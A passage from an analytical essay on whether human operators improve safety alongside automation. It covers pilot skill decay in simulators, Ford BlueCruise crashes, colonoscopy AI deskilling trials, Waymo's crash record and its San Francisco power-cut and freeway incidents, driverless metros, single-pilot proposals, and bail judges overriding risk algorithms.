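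His list has the same weakness as the cases it is based on. The Japan Airlines crew may have had every quality on it. To find out whether these qualities improve the odds, researchers would need to compare crews who succeeded with crews who failed, using judges who don't know the outcomes.

Some of the saves Reason admired involved no heroics. *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* describes a surgeon who was due to operate on a newborn whose heart had an unusual arrangement of arteries. He had never successfully repaired one, so he asked a colleague with a better record to do it, and the operation succeeded. Asking was hard in a profession that expected a good consultant to cope with anything. Nobody can say whether the baby would have died if the first surgeon had operated, but an organisation can teach and reward handing over a task, whereas it can't teach people to have Haynes's personality.

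### Which saves machines can learn

After Sioux City, engineers at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California wrote software to do what Fitch had done with the throttles. The pilot sets the direction and the angle of climb or descent on the autopilot panel, and the computer adjusts the thrust of each engine to achieve them. It measures the aircraft's motion continually and makes many small corrections, so it can damp the phugoid and steer at the same time. A NASA test pilot landed an F-15 fighter with the software in 1993. A test landing in an MD-11, the three-engined successor to the DC-10, followed in August 1995.

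So a computer could do what skilled DC-10 pilots had found nearly impossible in the NTSB's simulator. The task suits a machine because it requires quick, precise corrections to several things at once, which Fitts's team had listed among the strengths of machines in 1951. The test was easier than the real emergency because the MD-11 was undamaged and its crew could go back to the normal controls if something went wrong.

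Airlines did not adopt the software, and engineers found a simpler remedy for the DC-10. The NTSB describes a valve that closes automatically when one hydraulic system starts to lose fluid, so that a break in the tail can't drain the remaining fluid and the pilots keep some control of pitch and roll. The FAA ordered airlines to fit the valve to every DC-10 by July 1991. The manufacturer also sent airlines advice on flying with thrust alone, such as adding power just as the nose starts to fall and reducing it as soon as the nose rises, but warned that this did not guarantee a successful landing.

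Engineers could have done all this earlier. The Japan Airlines crash, four years before Sioux City, had shown that an airliner could lose all its hydraulics and that a crew could keep it flying for a while with the engines. But by the time of Flight 232, nobody had taken the emergency seriously enough to develop the valve or the software, so Haynes had to find out for himself that thrust would level the wings. A person on board who is as quick and lucky as Haynes can handle a failure before engineers have developed a response to it.

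In the Hudson landing, by contrast, a machine might have done better in the first half-minute. A computer can work out almost at once which runways a gliding aircraft can reach, and in the simulator an immediate turn toward a runway succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts. Some small aircraft already carry systems that choose an airport and land by themselves. But the computer would have had to determine that the engines were beyond recovery, and Sullenberger thought for a moment that the left one was coming back. It would also have needed rivers among its possible landing places, because a program that searched only for runways would have kept searching after none was in reach.

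## Whether operators can still step in after automation

The case for keeping operators rests largely on people like Chesley Sullenberger, who have done the work for years, but machines now do much of that work. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, an audit by the US transport department's inspector general, cites an FAA estimate that airline crews use automation for 90% of their time in flight. The auditors found that the FAA was poorly placed to say how often pilots fly by hand and had no sufficient process for assessing how well they do it.

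Operators can lose the ability to step in because their attention wanders when little happens, their skills fade without use, or they come to rely on a machine that is nearly always right. Bainbridge expected all three problems in 1983, but she had little data.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested attention and skill in 16 working airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots spent about five hours in a Boeing 747 simulator, flying into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used. At different times, the autopilot flew, the pilots flew by hand while following a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), or they had only the basic instruments. A second pilot carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

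About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, about the flight more generally, or about something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when following the flight director, and 7% when flying with only the basic instruments. These pilots knew that researchers were watching them, so pilots' minds may wander more often on a long, quiet night flight over the ocean.

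The pilots had kept most of their hand-flying skill. Only two of the 16 ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, yet when they flew the arrival that way, they left their course on just one of 48 occasions. Navigation was much harder. The researchers took away the flight computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and steers it from point to point, and had the pilots use radio beacons on the ground. None of them still practised this. All but one could tune the radio and all but one could fly to the beacon, so they remembered the procedure, but they then lost track of where they were and what came next. Three went below the minimum height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of all this in one's head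 is "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that normally report such failures. When one altimeter failed, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, which were working. All five who didn't compare them and seven of the 11 who did strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When a blocked sensor made every airspeed reading false, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

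Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues infer that pilots keep their mental skills only if they follow along while the automation works. But this is a correlation among 16 people, and there are other possible explanations, such as less careful pilots both daydreaming more and navigating worse. The study also had no comparison group of pilots from older cockpits, so it can't show how much skill these pilots had lost to automation.

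In 1971 Mengelkoch and two colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and tested the same pilots again after four months without flying. The pilots' control of the aircraft had held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. Casner's team found the same split.

This weakens the case for operators as a source of resilience, because the skills that fade are the ones their defenders value most. An autopilot can already hold a heading, but people are supposed to be better at noticing that the instruments disagree and working out why.

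### What the accident reports add

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found a manual handling error in over 60% of the accident reports it reviewed. This figure can't show that pilots' flying skills have declined, because the group chose accidents that involved control of the flight path and counted mistakes such as setting the wrong flaps or missing a taxiway as handling errors. Almost everyone it interviewed mentioned a possible decline in flying skills, but few had direct evidence because airlines don't usually collect it. The group cited a 1995 study by Veillette and colleagues, which compared pilots of more and less automated aircraft and found significant differences in how they handled the controls, especially when something was wrong.

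The group found that pilots had been overconfident in the automation in roughly a quarter of the accidents, and some had been reluctant to intervene. In more than half, investigators found that the pilots had become peripheral to the flying and were not ready to take over. The group blamed this partly on the equipment's reliability, since pilots who rarely see it fail check it less and may not notice that the autopilot has disconnected. Some airlines also told crews to prefer automation to flying by hand, and some pilots said they relied on the automation because they doubted their own skills. These problems can reinforce one another, because a pilot who doesn't trust her flying will practise it less.

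### Two crashes with BlueCruise

Drivers, who have far less training, can come to rely on a machine in the same way. Ford's BlueCruise steers the car and controls its speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver still has to watch the road. On 24 February 2024, a Ford using it on a motorway in San Antonio hit a stationary Honda and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed both of their drivers. Neither Ford recorded any braking or steering, by the driver or by the system, just before impact.

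The NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' over-reliance on BlueCruise contributed to both crashes. It also criticised the system meant to keep them attentive, which missed glances away from the road and could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held up in front of it. Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise and set BlueCruise to drive up to 20 mph above the speed limit.

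The investigations of the two crashes show a gap in BlueCruise's design. Ford relied on drivers to catch whatever the car missed, but a driver who wasn't watching the road could easily pass its attention check by accident. Two crashes can't show how often drivers stop paying attention, or whether people using BlueCruise crash more than other drivers. American regulators would struggle to find out, because no federal rule requires such systems to record data in a crash.

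### Doctors who lost their software for the day

The best-known medical evidence comes from Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four clinics introduced AI software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the software switched on or off depending on the date. This let Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) compare how the same 19 doctors did without it before and after they had grown used to it. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

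The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived. In the three months after, the rate on days when the software was off was 22.4% of 648 examinations, a fall of six percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less focused and motivated without it, although they didn't measure attention.

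The study had no comparison clinics without the software, so other changes that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so hurry remains a possible cause. Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest, as would be expected if those earlier rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

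When other doctors wrote to the journal about the study, the researchers replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way.

A Norwegian trial has since tested the idea with a different design. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

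| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors' gain while using the software was statistically significant. No group's unaided detection fell significantly afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas theirs had stopped. The loss in Poland may therefore have been real but temporary, or there may have been no real loss. The Norwegian study is too small to rule out some lasting loss, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors would allow a fall to about 23%. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both papers, and his Polish colleagues have called for better-controlled trials.

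### What keeps the ability alive

The clearest finding is that people pay more attention when they have more to do. In the 747 simulator, pilots' minds wandered 20% of the time with the flight computer and 5% without it. But too much work causes errors. While flying by hand, the pilots missed three of 96 speed targets on the approach to landing and 14 of 64 during the busier work of abandoning the landing.

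Practice has a more mixed record than its advocates suggest. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better on the three instrument failures than those who hadn't. Casner's team thought the training might cover only a few familiar failures. Trainers also told the working group that hand-flying exercises are so well known and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. Practice probably has to be varied and unexpected to help much in an emergency.

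In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommended that hospitals schedule regular work with the AI switched off and track doctors' results with and without it separately. Separate tracking would reveal a decline, but regular work without the AI may not prevent one. The apparent decline among the Polish doctors occurred even though they already had the software off for nearly half of their examinations.

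Displays can help an operator follow what a machine is doing, but there is little evidence for specific changes. After a 1996 FAA report found that pilots lost track of which mode the autopilot was in, manufacturers changed some displays so that pilots would check what the automation was doing instead of which setting they had selected. Some airlines required crews to call out every mode change. The working group judged these measures only partly successful, since investigators still cited wrong mode selections in 27% of the accidents it reviewed. On observed flights, calling out the modes correctly didn't fully protect crews from confusion. The crews who avoided confusion had worked out beforehand what the automation would do next.

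### One set of findings, two conclusions

People who want to remove the operator can cite this evidence. If experienced captains daydream while the autopilot flies and drivers don't brake for a stationary car, then a system that needs a person to watch it has a weak part that nobody has found a reliable way to strengthen. Casner's team doubted whether people can get much better at monitoring a machine that seldom fails. On this view, engineers should automate the emergencies too.

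Defenders of the operator blame how companies divide work between people and machines. The pilots lost the skills they had stopped using and kept the ones they had once practised thoroughly, so a company can choose which abilities its operators keep. The working group therefore recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to fly by hand. Van de Sande and colleagues take a middle position. They would give AI the tasks it demonstrably does better and deliberately maintain the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

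When automation makes drivers less attentive, its effect on safety depends heavily on how many hazards it handles itself. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers meet 1,000 hazards that would each cause a crash if nobody reacted. Attentive drivers who miss 1 in 100 would have 10 crashes. Now suppose automation takes over, and the bored drivers miss half of the hazards it leaves to them. If it handles 950 hazards, there are 25 crashes, so the partly automated car is much less safe than the old one. If it handles 980, there are 10 crashes, as before, and if it handles 990, there are 5.

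In all three cases, removing the driver would double the number of crashes, so even a driver who monitors poorly is worth keeping if the car stays the same and she causes no hazards of her own. The argument for removing her is stronger if her presence affects what the company builds. A company that can count on a driver to catch the last 50 hazards may sell a car that misses them, while a company that sells a driverless car has to deal with them itself.

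## What happened where the operator was taken out of vehicles

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sells rides in cars with nobody in the driver's seat to catch what the cars miss. Its fleet has quintupled to nearly 4,000 cars and covers 15 metropolitan areas, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. No other company has published as much evidence on what happens when cars drive in ordinary traffic without an operator in them.

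### Two comparisons with human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that, compared with human drivers on surface streets (roads other than freeways) in the same counties, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 82% fewer that injured anyone, and 82% fewer that set off an airbag. The 95% figure is based on about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% by chance alone.

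Waymo's analysts estimate the human crash rate from police-reported crashes, giving more weight to the parts of each city where the robotaxis drive most. For injury crashes, they also adjust for the 32% that go unreported. They can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data don't include it. They publish the crash list so that others can check the result.

Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report, so the count of three could rise as reports arrive. It counts only crashes in which something hit the Waymo, so if a driver swerved around a stopped robotaxi and hit a cyclist, the crash would not appear. The police data on human drivers have the same limit, so the comparison is fair, but it leaves out that harm. Waymo has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

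In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that automated vehicles would prevent only a third of crashes if their only advantages over human drivers were seeing better and staying sober. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a later study from the institute, compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same four urban areas.

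The researchers' main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report even light scrapes to the federal regulator, while human drivers often report nothing. They read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the incident if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They kept 64 of the 372 incidents involving driverless Waymos, which gave a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

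These judgments are subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. At the human rate, the Waymos would have had about 203 reportable crashes. They would reach that number only if 139 of the 308 incidents the researchers left out should have been counted.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 50 million, 2021–2024 |
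| Human drivers | Same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives | Whole urban areas, unweighted |
| Crashes counted | Those with an injury or an airbag deployment | Those a reasonable person would report |
| All counted crashes | Not combined | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with an injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

The two studies agree on injuries partly by coincidence. Waymo's analysts put the human rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the Institute's researchers put it at 1.27. The Institute's area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not drive, and its researchers did not adjust for unreported crashes. Both choices are reasonable, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact percentage. The Institute found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate,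 though that figure is based on two crashes.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of removing the driver. Some human drivers are drunk, and many drive old cars, while Waymo's cars are new. Car age seems to explain little, since a study of insurance claims cited by Waymo found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human-driven cars of recent model years. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymos in the Institute's sample were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. But airbag deployments don't depend on passengers, and they fell by as much as injuries did. No public data are good enough to compare Waymo with professional taxi drivers.

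Survivorship bias is a more serious worry. Waymo's record is good evidence about Waymo but much weaker evidence about driverless cars in general. Uber's programme closed after its car killed Elaine Herzberg. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ended driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes reportable, but they couldn't calculate a rate because Cruise did not publish its mileage. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers when they were introduced in Austin.

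The comparisons also leave out injuries to the test drivers who help train the cars. Engadget reports that TechCrunch obtained workplace safety data showing dozens of these injuries in a single year at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, many of them from sudden braking.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer stood in the road.

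SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to state regulators, gives the city's account. Waymo told the regulators that its 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. After 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. According to SFCTA, the county's transport planning body, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

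Firefighters on their way to the burning substation had to move a robotaxi. A second robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and a third blocked a fire engine heading to a fire in Chinatown. A dispatcher who called Waymo about the fire engine was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first warned companies to avoid the area. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the fire engine at 5:46 p.m. Waymo suspended its service nine minutes later.

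Emergency calls rose by about 40%, but most had nothing to do with robotaxis, and city staff found it hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut. They identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but thought 42 was an undercount because they were busy with the emergency.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. A shared pool of remote staff is vulnerable to this kind of failure. Suppose 20 people support 800 cars, each request takes a minute, and each car asks for help once an hour. About 13 requests arrive per minute, and the staff can handle 20. If the lights go out and each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving, the staff can keep only about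 200 cars moving at any time, and the other 600 each wait about half an hour for help.

If the fleet doubled and the staff did not, the wait would grow to more than an hour. When every car has a driver, the number of people available to make decisions grows with the fleet. A remote team is efficient as long as cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes them all need it at once. Software can also fail across a whole fleet. Engadget reports that a malfunction in Wuhan, China, stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road.

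Clearing such a jam is harder than helping one car. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, some Waymos were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small. It responded to the power cut by giving its cars information about outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but people will then check less often whether it is safe to go.

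### School buses, floods and closed lanes

On other occasions the cars kept going when they should have stopped, which puts people in more direct danger. According to Fortune, Texas officials recorded at least 19 cases in which Waymos illegally passed stopped school buses, some while children were getting on or off. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct the software. Having remote staff doesn't always help in these cases. The website TechYes lists one of the Austin school-bus incidents among those related to remote staff.

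In May 2026 Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. It recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

The freeway incidents are the most useful for judging how well engineers can repair such gaps. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in May, after its cars had driven into construction zones, and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. The company later resumed freeway service. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Three robotaxis entered an active construction zone on one freeway, and a robotaxi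 on another freeway tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway trips in other states too. On 30 November Rivers reported two recalls, each apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had already fixed the hand-signal problem with new software. Its interim remedy for the closed-lane problem was to keep the cars off freeways.

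Waymo's record only partly supports the argument that engineers can correct a fault once for a whole fleet. The company can update thousands of cars quickly, but California's regulator said the November incidents happened despite corrective action taken after the May incidents. Until a correction works, every car in the fleet has the same fault.

Companies often call these situations "edge cases", meaning ones so unusual that nobody planned for them. A federal regulator rejected that description in a July 2026 letter, writing that emergency scenes are "not rare or extreme". A city might have several fires and road closures in a day, though any one driver seldom encounters them.

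Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and drive into floods. The regulators acted on incident counts without a human rate for comparison, so these cases show that Waymo's cars handle some situations badly, but not that they handle them worse than people do.

### Who did the work instead

Waymo (2026) said in February that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The agents advise the cars but don't steer them. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a separate team in the United States, which responds to crashes and other safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle.

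Waymo has removed most of the labour of driving and moved part of the judgment to people who see the street through a screen. They have the job Bainbridge warned about, because the car sends them only the situations it can't resolve. They also start each case without having watched it develop.

When remote staff can't help, the work passes to whoever is nearby.

| Situation | What the cars did | Who had to deal with it |
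|---|---|---|
| Power cut, December 2025 | Stopped in the road | Remote staff, dispatchers, firefighters, bus passengers |
| School buses, 2025 | Drove past | Children and school bus drivers |
| Fourth of July crowds, San Francisco, 2026 | Blocked junctions, some for hours | Other drivers |
| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Drove in | Construction workers and police |

According to San Francisco's filing, firefighters with a robotaxi in their way first try to direct it with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's speaker, and if that fails may take control and move it themselves. GSMinfo, summarising an investigation by Fast Company, says that police in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo so that it calls for support. The firefighters and police become operators for a few minutes, with little practice and other work to do. At a hearing in March 2026,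 city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on first responders.

Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. The training may shorten delays, but it also shows that public employees now do part of the driver's job. Any estimate of the labour saved should include their time.

Waymo also still uses drivers where its software isn't ready. After California's order, it said it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

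### Trains on closed tracks

Driverless metros have a longer history. Kobe in Japan opened one in 1981 and Lille in France in 1983, and by the end of 2012 Paris had converted its oldest line, which had used drivers for more than a century. Before removing the driver, designers prevented most unexpected events by running the trains on tracks that no other traffic uses and, at many stations, installing platform doors that keep people off the rails.

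Stopping is also a safe response to most faults on a metro. A stopped train blocks only the trains behind it, which the signalling system stops as well, whereas a stopped car can block an ambulance. Metros therefore come close to meeting Bainbridge's condition for automatic shutdown.

Driverless trains can still fail in ways that a driver would probably notice. In Yokohama in 2019, a driverless train set off from a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring 14 people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, but the control system registered the change as complete. A driver in the cab would have felt the train move backwards. The railway company put drivers on its trains for nearly three months while engineers changed the design.

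Failures that stop a whole driverless metro resemble San Francisco's power cut. In July 2014 Vancouver's SkyTrain broke down twice in five days, the second time because an electrician had accidentally cut power to the control centre. Some passengers forced open the doors and walked along the elevated track. No driver was aboard, so staff had to reach the trains before moving them. A metro without drivers still needs people who can get to a train quickly. London's Docklands Light Railway has a staff member on each train who can drive it if necessary.

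### The second pilot and the emergency button

An airliner can't stop when something goes wrong, so removing pilots is harder to justify. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a study of flying with fewer than two pilots at the controls. The more modest option kept two pilots on board but let one rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. They worried that nobody might notice if the lone pilot collapsed, that the resting pilot would need time to become fully alert after waking, and that nobody would check the lone pilot's work.

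This does not show that the arrangement is more dangerous. The agency expects anyone who wants to remove a pilot to prove that safety won't suffer, which is a stricter test than American states have set for robotaxis.

Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus was working with Cathay Pacific on long-haul flights that would have one pilot in the cockpit for much of the cruise. Supporters argue that better automation could monitor the lone pilot and that the crew would be better rested for the landing. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, campaigns against the idea and says that airlines and manufacturers mainly want to save money. Pilots also have an interest in keeping their jobs, so neither side's motives settle the matter.

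A Lufthansa flight to Seville in February 2024 supports part of the case for removing operators and part of the case for keeping them. The co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet, and the Airbus flew for about ten minutes without a conscious pilot at the controls. The autopilot held it steady, but the captain had to get back into the cockpit, take over and land in Madrid.

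Some small aircraft can now do that last part themselves. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, sells a system that passengers can start with a button and that can also start itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, announces its plans by radio, lands and stops. American regulators first approved it in 2020. It first completed a landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The two pilots were conscious but chose to leave the system on.

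One good landing shows that the system can work in a real emergency but is little evidence of how often it will. The system can't follow spoken instructions from air traffic controllers, so they have to keep other aircraft out of its way. But if the only pilot is unconscious, the alternative is usually a crash or an untrained passenger at the controls, so a system that succeeded half the time would be a large improvement. To replace a healthy pilot, the system would need a much higher success rate.

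### Adding up the average and the rare event

If Waymo's figures are roughly right, its cars' known failures have caused far fewer serious crashes than the cars have prevented. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety offices, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He has a point, since the news covers stranded robotaxis but not the crashes that robotaxis avoid.

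At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February, its fleet would have driven about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November and avoided between four and five serious crashes. The 11 freeway incidents in that period would have cancelled this benefit only if each had about a 40% chance of seriously injuring someone. None injured anyone, and the real chance was probably much lower.

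But that calculation offsets a danger on freeways with a benefit on city streets, and Waymo can provide one service without the other. A single average for the whole fleet would hide that option. There is evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, but there is none for freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles to publish a comparison. California's regulator took the cars off freeways and let them stay on city streets.

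Analysts also have to include harm that does not appear in crash statistics. A 40-minute ambulance delay may make no difference to one patient and kill another, so they would have to estimate the harm from each delay and add it to the harm from crashes.

Rare disasters are the hardest to include, because even 271 million miles of driving may not contain one. Suppose a city's robotaxis prevent 15 serious injuries a year but block the roads during an earthquake that strikes once in 30 years. Over those 30 years, they would still do more good than harm unless the blocked roads led to more than 450 serious injuries. That threshold is high for a small fleet but less reassuring for a large one, because injuries prevented grow roughly in line with miles driven, while a jam can grow faster than the fleet if the company doesn't add remote staff.

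San Francisco has asked regulators to require each company to have an emergency plan scaled to the size of its fleet and to test it in exercises with the city. A plan that got the cars off the main emergency routes would reduce the harm from an earthquake while still preventing the 15 injuries each year.

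## Whether a person improves AI-automated professional work

Companies that automate professional work usually keep a person involved, unlike Waymo, which runs its cars with nobody at the wheel. AI writes the program, reads the scan or scores the defendant, and a programmer, radiologist or judge reviews the result. The reviewer's job might be to check every output, overrule the AI in unusual cases, notice when it has taken a wrong direction, or repair the damage after a failure. Evidence that people do one of these jobs well is only weak evidence that they do the others well.

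### Overruling a formula

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting how people will behave, such as whether a parolee will offend again. A clinician can study the person and form a judgment, or a formula can combine a few recorded facts the same way every time. The formula usually did at least as well. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl wrote that later studies had overwhelmingly agreed, and that no more than 5% of 136 studies found the clinician more accurate. The formulas' advantage was modest, though. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) combined 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found that statistical methods were 13% more accurate in the most rigorous studies.

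Meehl also described a case in which anyone sensible would overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are rare. Defenders of human operators make the same argument about pilots and nurses, who can act on a decisive fact that the designer left out.

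It is hard to tell a broken leg (a fact the formula misses that makes its prediction wrong) from an irrelevant detail. With a yes-or-no prediction, overruling the formula reduces errors only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the overruled cases. Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. If someone overrules it in 100 cases chosen at random, she corrects about 20 errors and creates about 80, so total errors rise from 200 to 260. If all 100 cases are broken legs, total errors fall to 100.

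*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how well bail judges choose when to overrule an algorithm's recommendations. In a large American city, an algorithm scored each arrested person's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, then recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it for any reason. Across 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the 62 judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

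Someone in jail can't miss a court date, so the records don't show whether the judge or the algorithm was right about the people judges detained. The court's rota assigned judges to defendants more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Their cases therefore show roughly how all defendants below that score would behave if released. The researchers used those cases to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did.

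On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Mercy is unlikely to explain the poor results, because the comparison held each judge's release rate fixed and the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

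These judges had little opportunity to discover a rare, decisive fact that the algorithm did not take into account, because they usually decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report contained some facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the details of the charge and whether the defendant was homeless, and the better judges seem to have used such facts well. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the worse judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

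A court would struggle to identify the better judges if it wanted to let only them overrule the algorithm. The better judges had about as much experience as the others and similar politics, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. Even with hundreds of cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably which ones were good.

Studies in other fields also found that many overrides do harm. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overruled a recommendation made worse hires. In another, most departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat could not be justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment. But a third found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

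### Checking every output

In many workplaces, the person sees the AI's answer in every case before giving her own. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, the pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

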